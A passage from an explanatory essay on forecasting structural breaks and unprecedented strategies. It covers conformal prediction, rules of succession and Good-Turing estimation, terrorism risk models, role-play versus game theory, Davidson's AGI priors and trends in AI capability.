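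Gibbs and Candès proved that the adaptive method's long-run miss rate approaches the target no matter how the data change. They tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, using ranges based on the previous 1,250 trading days. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far more often than 10% of the time, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to the target. The adaptive method also did well on the other 11 shares.

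The guarantee covers only the average over a long period. For a 10% target and their γ, the miss rate after T outcomes differs from the target by at most 181 ÷ T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 days and about 2 after 10,000. A shift larger than every past error would cause about 20 misses in a row before the range became wide enough. That would take a month of trading on daily data and 20 years on the railway's yearly data. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the range swing between too narrow and too wide.

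Later work confirms that the idea helps after a shift, but it can make ranges wider than necessary. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a review with its own experiments, found that standard ranges failed after an abrupt shift, while adaptive ranges and most methods that give recent errors more weight returned to 90% coverage. According to *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), adaptive methods recover mainly by widening every range, including those that were already wide enough. The paper's own method, which relies more on errors made in similar conditions, recovered with much narrower ranges.

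### Before the data change

In the first year of the new ticket, the plain average and the latest-growth rule were both wrong by 4. Hendry says that, in general, his robust devices are just as biased as ordinary models when a break comes after the forecast. Intercept correction and adaptive ranges need at least one error before they can adjust, and a shorter window helps only once it contains data from after the break.

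The delay in detecting a break depends on how often new data arrive. Collecting three observations takes three days for a share price and twelve years for a presidential nomination. On 11 September, the passengers on Flight 93 learned of two crashes before they acted, while those on the first plane had no such warning.

*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) tries to remove the delay by modelling how a series switches between states, so that forecast ranges can widen before a likely switch. This could work for electricity demand, which switches between weekday and weekend patterns. It would not help with a strategy nobody has used, because the model can only predict states it has learned from past data.

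An announcement can give a forecaster the date of a break before any data show it. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) notes that the existing guarantees for adaptive ranges do not use such dates, and works out what using them would add. When the Federal Reserve announced in October 2008 that it would pay interest on reserves, forecasters could have stopped trusting the old money multiplier that day, but they would still have had no American data on where it would settle.

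## How much probability should go to a strategy nobody has tried?

A strategy nobody has tried has a frequency of zero in the historical record. Forecasters who gave every such strategy a probability of zero would be assuming that nobody ever does anything new. Statisticians have worked on general forms of this problem since the eighteenth century, and their rules give forecasters a starting point.

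### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, covers any event that either happens or doesn't in each trial. If it has happened S times in N trials, then:

chance that it happens next time = (S + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an event that has never happened in N trials has a 1 ÷ (N + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If a method of attack appears in none of 60 recorded attacks, its chance of appearing in the next is 1 in 62, or 1.6%. Its chance of appearing at least once in the next k attacks is k ÷ (N + k + 1), which is almost 50%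 for the next 60.

Laplace's rule of succession implies that anything imaginable will eventually happen, because the chance it gives an event of occurring at least once approaches 100% as the number of future cases grows. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2023) discuss the biologist's alternative, which gives some probability to an event never happening. That is more sensible for strategies, since some are impossible and others will never appeal to anyone.

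The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1 in 3. If each year is a trial, it is 10 in 21, or 48%, and as the periods get shorter it approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit, which for an event that has not happened in T years gives:

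chance that it happens in the next t years = t ÷ (T + t)

A strategy that nobody has used in 40 years would then have a 20% chance of appearing in the next ten. They warn that this is too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

A forecaster who lists 100 untried strategies and gives each a chance of 1 in 62 has assigned more than 100% in total. Laplace's version for several possible outcomes avoids this by adding one imaginary case of each. With 20 known strategies and 10 untried ones, it gives the untried ones 11% between them. With 100 untried ones it gives them 56%, so the answer depends on how many untried strategies the forecaster lists.

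### Counting the kinds that appear once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to avoid the list while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They estimated the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation is of a kind that has not appeared before:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds that appear exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a record of 60 attacks contains 9 methods that attackers used only once. The estimated chance that the next attack uses a method missing from the record is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a workshop report, presents this formula as a tool for rare events and discusses terrorism, where there are many possible targets and groups.

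This works because the record shows how often an attack's method would have been new to someone who knew about all the other attacks. Of the 60 attacks, 9 used a method that no other attack used. An attack picked at random therefore has a 9 in 60 chance of using a method that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 59.

The algebra gives the same result. If a method has probability p, the chance that it is missing from n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. These two quantities differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare method. For a method with a 2% probability and a record of 60 attacks, the quantities are 0.595% and 0.607%.

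The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reports a bound that limits the excess to about 3 percentage points for 60 observations. Chance variation causes larger errors. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the expected squared error at about 0.61 ÷ n in the worst case, which means a typical error of 10 percentage points for 60 attacks. The true figure behind the 15% could easily be 8% or 25%.

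The formula does worst when new kinds are very rare. If every method in the record appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, the same as the forecaster's starting estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the missing mass with reliably small relative error without some assumption about the probabilities of the kinds.

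### Zabell's rule for the unforeseen

In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that never assigns zero probability to an outcome that hasn't been seen before, but he gave no clear justification for it. The mathematician Sandy Zabell supplied a justification in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992).

The difficulty is that a Bayesian assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes and then updates them as evidence arrives. Nobody can assign a probability to a species of animal they have never imagined. But Zabell points out that they can still have beliefs about the pattern of repeats, such as how many species will turn up once and how many twice. His condition is that any two records with the same pattern are equally probable. This is exchangeability, applied to the pattern of repeats instead of to named outcomes. Among the beliefs that meet this condition,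 he singles out a family that represents knowing very little in advance. For that family:

chance that the next case is of a new kind = θ ÷ (N + θ)

chance that it is of a kind that has appeared n times = n ÷ (N + θ)

The number θ measures how readily new kinds appear. When θ is 1, the result is De Morgan's rule for someone who starts out knowing of no kinds, and the chance of a new method after 60 attacks is 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

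Zabell illustrates the rule with an urn that starts with a single black ball. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour. After 60 draws the urn holds 60 coloured balls and the black one, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1 in 61.

The 1.6% is far below the 15% from Good and Turing's formula only because θ = 1 fits the invented record badly. Under Zabell's rule, the expected number of methods that appear once is N × θ ÷ (N − 1 + θ). For 60 attacks and θ = 1, that is 1, but the record has 9. Raising θ to about 10.4 makes the expected number 9 and puts the chance of a new method at 14.8%. So a forecaster with a decent record should base the probability on the number of methods that appear once, and use θ = 1 only when there is little other evidence.

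Zabell's rule implies that, for any fixed θ, the chance of something new falls towards zero as the record grows. That makes sense for species on an island, which a naturalist will eventually have catalogued, but it is doubtful for strategies because people can keep inventing them. Zabell mentions an earlier model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers in which the rate of novelty does not fall to zero.

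### After the discovery

When forecasters learn of a new strategy, they have to add it to their list of possibilities. Bayes' rule only works in the other direction, by ruling possibilities out and scaling up those that remain. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proved that the old possibilities should keep their relative odds when the list grows. Their proof rests on assumptions about consistent choice, chiefly that a discovery should not change anyone's preferences among options that differ only in the old possibilities.

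Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability that the next attack will be a bombing, 30% that it will be a kidnapping and 20% that it will be a hijacking. The forecaster then learns that attackers could use drones, and gives a drone attack 10%. The other three fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, so a bombing is still two and a half times as likely as a hijacking.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the theory does not supply the 10%, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply its starting probabilities either. In a sequel, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, but there too the probability comes from the person's own choices, not a formula.

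Keeping the old odds is reasonable when a discovery carries no information about the old possibilities, but discoveries often do carry some. If drones mainly appeal to groups that would otherwise have planted bombs, most of the 10% assigned to drones should come from the probability of bombings. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened the theory so that a discovery can rule out some old possibilities.

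### Combining the pieces

A forecaster can now adjust a base rate with the same kind of formula that allowed for broken patterns. Let q be the chance that the actor uses an unprecedented strategy:

forecast = (1 − q) × base rate + q × chance of the outcome under a new strategy

Suppose an outcome, such as an attack that kills more than a hundred people, has followed 0.5% of past attacks. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the next attacker will try something new, and a 20% chance that a new method would have this outcome. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%, almost five times the base rate. The next table doubles each input in turn:

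| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Base rate of 1% instead of 0.5% | 2.9% |
| q of 20% instead of 10% | 4.4% |
| Chance under a new strategy of 40% instead of 20% | 4.45% |

The two guesses about the new strategy matter about equally, and each matters far more than the base rate, which is the only input with much data behind it. So more research on past attacks would barely improve this forecast. For a common outcome, the base rate matters far more than the guesses. If the base rate were 40%, the same two guesses would change the forecast only to 38%.

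Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that a scientific calculation of catastrophic risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They considered the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate. It could if the estimate were a middling probability, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

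Counting one-off methods puts q at 15% and the forecast at 3.4%. Zabell's rule with θ = 1 puts q at 1.6% and the forecast at 0.8%. The chance that a new method has the outcome is harder to estimate, but the record can help because every method in it was new once. If the 60 attacks involved 20 methods, and the outcome occurred on the first use of 4 of them, that suggests 20%. The sample is small, though, and the usual 95% range for 4 out of 20 is roughly 8% to 42%. With q at 10%, that range puts the forecast between a little over 1% and nearly 5%.

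### Where counting goes wrong

Good and Turing's formula assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed set of probabilities. Attackers may violate this assumption by choosing a method because nobody has used it, as al-Qaeda did in 2001, when its plan depended on crews expecting an ordinary hijacking. Defenders also change the probabilities when they block a popular method, so a rate of novelty measured before airports had metal detectors may not have held afterwards.

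Attacks are not independent either, so the formula can give perverse results. Suppose a forecaster adds to the record of 60 four hijackings that were part of a single plan and used the same new method. That method appears four times, so it does not count as a one-off, and the estimated chance of a surprise falls from 9 in 60, or 15%, to 9 in 64, or 14%, even though the attackers have just surprised everyone. If the forecaster counts the four as one plot, the estimate rises to 10 in 61, or 16%, which makes more sense.

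The answer also depends on how the forecaster sorts attacks into kinds. With broad labels such as "bombing" and "kidnapping", every kind may appear many times, and the missing mass is zero. If the label includes the weapon, the target and the city, all 60 attacks may be unique, and the missing mass is 100%. A workable rule is to treat two attacks as the same kind if the forecaster would use the same base rate for both. This ties the labels to the outcome but leaves room for judgement, so the forecaster should check how much the answer changes under another reasonable set of labels.

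Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not show how much harm a new method would do. Most new methods probably fail or do ordinary damage, but a few could be far worse than anything in the record, so the severity of attacks needs a separate model. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard ask how likely another attack on the scale of 11 September is, and note that the answer depends partly on whether the same processes produce both small attacks and rare, very large ones.

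These methods settle little about strategies that are specific, untried and potentially enormous in their effects, such as nuclear terrorism. According to Downes and Hobbs (2017), published estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of up to a billion. Counting past attacks cannot narrow that range much, because the disagreement is about matters the record does not cover, such as how hard it is to obtain nuclear material.

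### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has also never been built. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a modified form of Laplace's rule to estimate how likely AGI was to arrive by 2036. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become and used only the effort so far, the fact that it had not yet produced AGI, and the record of comparable projects.

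Laplace's rule treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this estimate because the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project.

His remedy was to choose the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first year, from other evidence. He looked at several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, for which he listed 11 successes with a median time of 75 years. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 a year. He called all these arguments weak, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300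 as his best guess. If the first-trial probability is 1 ÷ F, then after n failures:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (F + n)

If F is 300 and there have been 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%. The formula includes one imaginary success, as Laplace's does. Davidson also tried half a success, but it made little difference.

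What made more difference was the definition of a trial. Calendar years ignore how fast the effort is growing, so he also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Both were growing quickly, which packs more trials into the years before 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
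|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave the three versions equal weight, put 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for how well each version had predicted the failures so far. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

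A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI is not clearly defined and that the method is therefore useless. Davidson defends the trials as only a device for spreading probability over different amounts of effort. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early decades, but after about 50 years the two models agreed to within a factor of two. This answers the objection about trials, but the inputs remain subjective, as Davidson acknowledges.

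Some of those inputs now look too low. Davidson used two possible costs for the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion, and gave slightly more weight to the lower one. GPT-3, the largest in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the lower figure 13 years early. Using only the higher figure raises the estimate based on computing power from 15% to 20%, but raises the overall estimate by less than two percentage points.

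The method ignores how close AI systems are to AGI, and that omission matters much more. In 2021 Davidson warned that it made the near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. Since then, AI systems have become able to do a large share of the tasks in his definition. Yet if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will include six more failures, and its probability for 2036 will have dropped from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and that evidence should by now count for far more than the starting figure.

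## Can new strategies be foreseen from the actors' incentives?

Counting past cases can suggest how likely actors are to try something new, but not what they will try. To predict that, a forecaster can ask what the actors want, what they can do and which option would serve them best. This reasoning works well when one option becomes harder. Groups that took hostages on planes still wanted hostages after airports installed metal detectors, so the rise in kidnappings that Enders and Sandler measured was foreseeable. The reasoning is more difficult when the best option is one the forecaster has not thought of.

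### Attackers who adapt

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by how many people terrorists could be expected to kill with them. Its analysts used an event tree, a method from nuclear reactor safety that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. According to a later review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the tree had 17 stages, including the choice of agent and the choice among eight kinds of target. Experts estimated the probability of each branch.

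A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, carried out that review and in 2008 advised the department not to use the assessment. The committee found mathematical errors, but its main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events. Terrorists, unlike failing reactor valves, look for weaknesses and change their plans when defences change. The experts could give a range of probabilities and let them depend on earlier stages, but the probability of a choice did not depend on how much damage it would do. The committee concluded that this probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

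One alternative that the committee proposed has three steps. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the harm with whatever is in place. The defender works backwards and picks the investment that leaves the attacker with the least damaging best option:

expected damage = min over defences [ max over attacks ( min over responses ( damage ) ) ]

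Brown and Cox (2011) show the difference this makes with an example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can afford one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can spend everything on defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the money, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

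An analyst who treats the attacker's choice as fixed will expect plan B and spend all the money defending against it, which leaves an expected 60,000 deaths if the attacker sticks with B. But if the attacker sees this and wants to kill as many people as possible, plan A becomes the better choice, with an expected 300,000 deaths. Splitting the money between the two defenses limits the attacker's best option to an expected 120,000 deaths, so under its method the committee would recommend a split.

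Brown and Cox show that the same mistake is possible even if the defences are secret and the attacker wants only to succeed. The attacker may learn something that the defender doesn't know. This table works out their example for different amounts of research, assuming that an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A:

| What the attacker can learn first | Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected deaths, all money on B | Expected deaths, money split |
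|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single correct probability for plan A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which again means splitting the money.

Other risk analysts had argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist attack, depends on what the assessor knows. Brown and Cox reply that terrorists act on their own information, which may include the assessment itself. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker always avoids the top two and the bottom two, any ranking the experts publish will be wrong. Brown helped write the three-step model for the committee, so he is not a neutral critic.

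These models depend on knowing the attacker's goals. The committee assumed that al-Qaeda wanted to maximise the deaths that the United States wanted to minimise, and noted that any other goal would be better for the defender. The assumption is therefore useful for planning defences, but it doesn't make the predicted attack likely. A wrong assumption about goals also led the Federal Aviation Administration's analysts to underrate suicide hijacking in 1999.

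The attacker in such a model can also choose only from the attacks the analysts listed. To find others, the committee suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of its report, notes that TOPOFF 3, the largest American terrorism exercise up to that time, had scripted the attacks in advance. The exercise could therefore test how officials would respond but not what attackers would think of.

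### Role-players against game theorists

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three competing companies. The new companies had no track record, so executives at Contact Energy, a private rival, role-played their managers. The executives ignored the results because the role-players' behaviour was so unlike what they expected from the real companies. One of Contact's managers later said that the role-play had predicted what happened and that game theory had been no help.

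Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tells that story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) and then tests whether it holds more generally. He took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and wrote or borrowed a one- or two-page description of each. Some students read a description and picked the most likely outcome from a list. Others each took one role, acted out the dispute as a group for up to about an hour, and reported the outcome they reached. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 took part.

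In that first study, which covered six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, the students who only read the descriptions 28% and the role-playing groups 64%. Guessing at random would have been right 27% of the time. Commentators suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast, and reported the combined results in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). The table also includes a method called structured analogies, which he tested on the same conflicts with J. Scott Armstrong. The figures are the percentage of forecasts that were right:

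| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 | 27 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 | 57 |
| A manufacturer asks supermarkets to sell its appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 | 50 |
| One phone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
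| Steel executives decide whether to build new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 | 38 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 | 36 |
| Iraq threatens to bomb a Syrian dam in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Nurses threaten further strikes over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 | 46 |

Role-players' forecasts were more accurate than game theorists' in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. The most common answer among the role-playing groups was right for seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than the others. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how often each group would be right, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

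The game theorists' average fell from 37% to 31% partly because Green dropped a conflict they had forecast well. In that conflict, between a drug company's board and its customers, 84% of the game theorists predicted the outcome, compared with 76% of the role-playing groups. Green left it out because only the board took part in the role-play, so the two sides never interacted. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removes the one case where an actor simply pursued its own interest, as simple game theory assumes.

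Green's studies tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. In the first study, the game theorists reported spending an average of about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. Six who declined to take part told him that it was inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems.

The role-players seem to have gained their advantage from interacting. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to imagine themselves in each party's position and predict what it would do, without acting anything out. This did not improve accuracy. Groups of novices who interacted were right 60% of the time on the same nine conflicts. Interacting lets a group see how each side responds to the other's reactions, which a person thinking alone has to work out.

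For a forecaster worried about new strategies, the main weakness of these experiments is that role-players chose from a list of outcomes. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was written after the conflict had ended, and in every case it included the real outcome or something close to it. So the experiments show that role-players are good at choosing among listed outcomes, but not whether they would have come up with an outcome missing from the list.

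The artists' protest is the most useful case here because the real outcome surprised nearly everybody. The Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. Only one game theorist in 17 predicted this, and the most common forecast was a compromise. Four of the 14 role-playing groups reached the real outcome, and most of the rest reached something similar. A forecaster who took the most common role-playing result would still have been wrong, but using the share of groups as a rough probability would have given the real outcome a 29% chance, compared with 6% from the game theorists' forecasts.

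All of these results come from Green and Armstrong, who worked together, and eight conflicts is a small sample. An independent replication with lists written before the outcome would be more informative than further studies of the same kind.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts in conflict, forecasting and related fields to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each was from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one on a list of possible outcomes. The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as that expert's forecast. This is reference class forecasting with a very small class. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used their unaided judgement.

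Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though this is based on only 23 forecasts. In an earlier draft of the study, Green and Armstrong (2004) also report 22 cases in which experts made predictions that differed from what their own analogies implied. In those cases, the experts' predictions were right 25% of the time and the analogies were right 45% of the time. This supports Flyvbjerg's distrust of adjustments based on judgement.

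The method can suggest a strategy that is new to one field but familiar in another, as suicide attacks were before 2001. But an action that nobody has taken anywhere has no exact analogy, so the method can suggest only the most similar action that someone has taken.

### Language models as players

Role-play takes many people. Green's first study used 933 participants to produce 158 forecasts. Language models could play the same parts thousands of times at little cost, so several recent studies have tried them.

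*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six language models with human players in simulated international crises. Agreement between the models' choices and the humans' ranged from about 0.25 to 0.54 in the first round, depending on the model, and fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 in the second. The models' choices also agreed slightly more with one another than with the humans', so a forecaster who consults six models gets fewer than six independent predictions.

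In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of nuclear powers and predicted each other's next move on a numbered ladder of escalation. The average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. These errors are modest on a ladder where nuclear posturing stands at 175 and a threat of strategic nuclear war at 850. But the models were sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments, and GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than it met. In one game a player signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened strategic nuclear war. Forecasters most need to foresee moves like that, and the average error is a poor measure of how well the models did so.

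Both studies scored the models against other players, not against the decisions of real governments. A test like Green's would be hard to run on past conflicts because the models' training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore an outcome it was trained on doesn't reliably work, so it uses a conflict that began after the models were trained. Green's players did well only when they interacted, so it may make sense to test models in groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) takes that approach to foreign-policy experiments.

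### Conditional forecasts

Once somebody has thought of a strategy, a forecaster can make a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if a named actor does or does not take a named action. Sarma and colleagues recommend such forecasts for AI policy, for example of how the expected date of AGI changes under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them decide whether to act, because they also need to know whether acting would change that chance.

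Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, because an action is also evidence about the situation that led to it. Suppose hospitals tend to make high pay offers to unions that are already angry:

| | Chance of a strike after a high offer | Chance of a strike after a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Angry union | 40% | 70% |
| Calm union | 5% | 10% |

A high offer makes a strike less likely in both rows. But if 90% of high offers go to angry unions and 90% of low offers go to calm ones, the chance of a strike is 36.5% after a high offer and 16% after a low one. Both forecasts are correct, but a manager who took them as the effects of the offers would make a low offer to an angry union. The forecaster should therefore state the circumstances as well as the action, or ask what would happen if the manager chose the offer by tossing a coin.

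Sarma and colleagues also advise choosing triggers in advance, meaning observable events that will force a reassessment. Two of their examples are an AI system completing multi-week software projects without help and AI systems largely automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios in which AGI is far away.

A trigger makes it harder to explain away an awkward observation. It can also work sooner than a statistical test, since one event may be enough. But somebody has to think of it in advance. If a company reached AGI by a route that didn't involve long software projects, the first trigger would not go off. Sarma and colleagues therefore want planners to track many indicators at once and look for sudden jumps as well as trends.

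### Scenarios and wargames

A scenario combines conditional forecasts into a story. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI companies and governments might act as AI begins to speed up AI research. It draws on about 25 wargames in which people played those companies and governments. Wargames suit a subject with no close precedent because players who have to respond to each other may find moves that a writer working alone would miss, though that doesn't guarantee an accurate scenario.

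The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to come true as written. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because details make a story easier to believe. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break with or without an invasion.

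If players make a move in 5 of 25 wargames, that shows how readily it occurs to people with their briefing and background, not how likely real leaders are to make it. Real leaders may have different goals, better information and months to think. Players who know one another's views or have read the same scenario also tend to make the same moves, so 25 games may provide much less evidence than 25 independent cases.

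Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for plausible, serious events that would be difficult to handle, and they do so without first agreeing on how likely those events are. This is sensible when preparation costs little compared with the harm, but a planner with a limited budget still has to choose between scenarios, which requires at least a rough probability for each. A wargame can add a strategy to the forecaster's list. The forecaster must then estimate how likely the actor is to use it and what would follow, and leave some probability for moves that none of the players thought of.

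## Did new training strategies break the trends in AI capability?

AI companies have made two changes in strategy that older data on AI progress could not reflect. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and its rivals soon did the same. More recently, the companies have handed much of their own research and programming to AI systems. Either change could have made capabilities grow faster than forecasters would expect from extending the old trend.

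### Two measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes it and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

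Averaging raw scores would not work over several years, because old models fail nearly all the hard tests and new ones pass nearly all the easy ones. Epoch AI instead borrows a formula from exam design, which it spells out for a mathematics index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026):

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 73%, 88% and 95%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so two models that never took the same test can appear on one scale.

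A point on such a scale has no meaning outside the formula, unlike a kilogram or a dollar. "Progress has doubled" means that models' scores on this scale are rising twice as fast, and another reasonable formula might stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

### What o1 did differently

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. They already knew that a model does better on hard problems if the user tells it to work step by step. OpenAI trained o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, to do this well without being told. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded.

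OpenAI kept most of the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method with its R1 model in January 2025. The trainers collect problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its working and an answer, and when the answer is right, the training makes similar working more likely. DeepSeek reported that this raised one model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from about 16% to more than 70%. During training, the model also learned to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes.

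Companies could now also improve results by doing more of this training and by letting a model think longer about each question. Google DeepMind released a reasoning model the day after R1 came out, and Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025. Epoch AI counts every model released after 27 February 2025 as a reasoning model. That date was less than six months after OpenAI released its first one. Copying this fast can turn one company's new strategy into a structural break for a whole industry.

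### The bend in the trend

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had been rising by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since. Growth in METR's time horizon had also sped up by 40% from October 2024. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, growing 40% faster would mean doubling every five.

Since a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, Epoch AI tested in April 2026 how well different curves predicted data they had not yet seen. It compared eight curves, where y is the score and t is time:

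| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The pace never changed |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one bend | A new pace but no jump |
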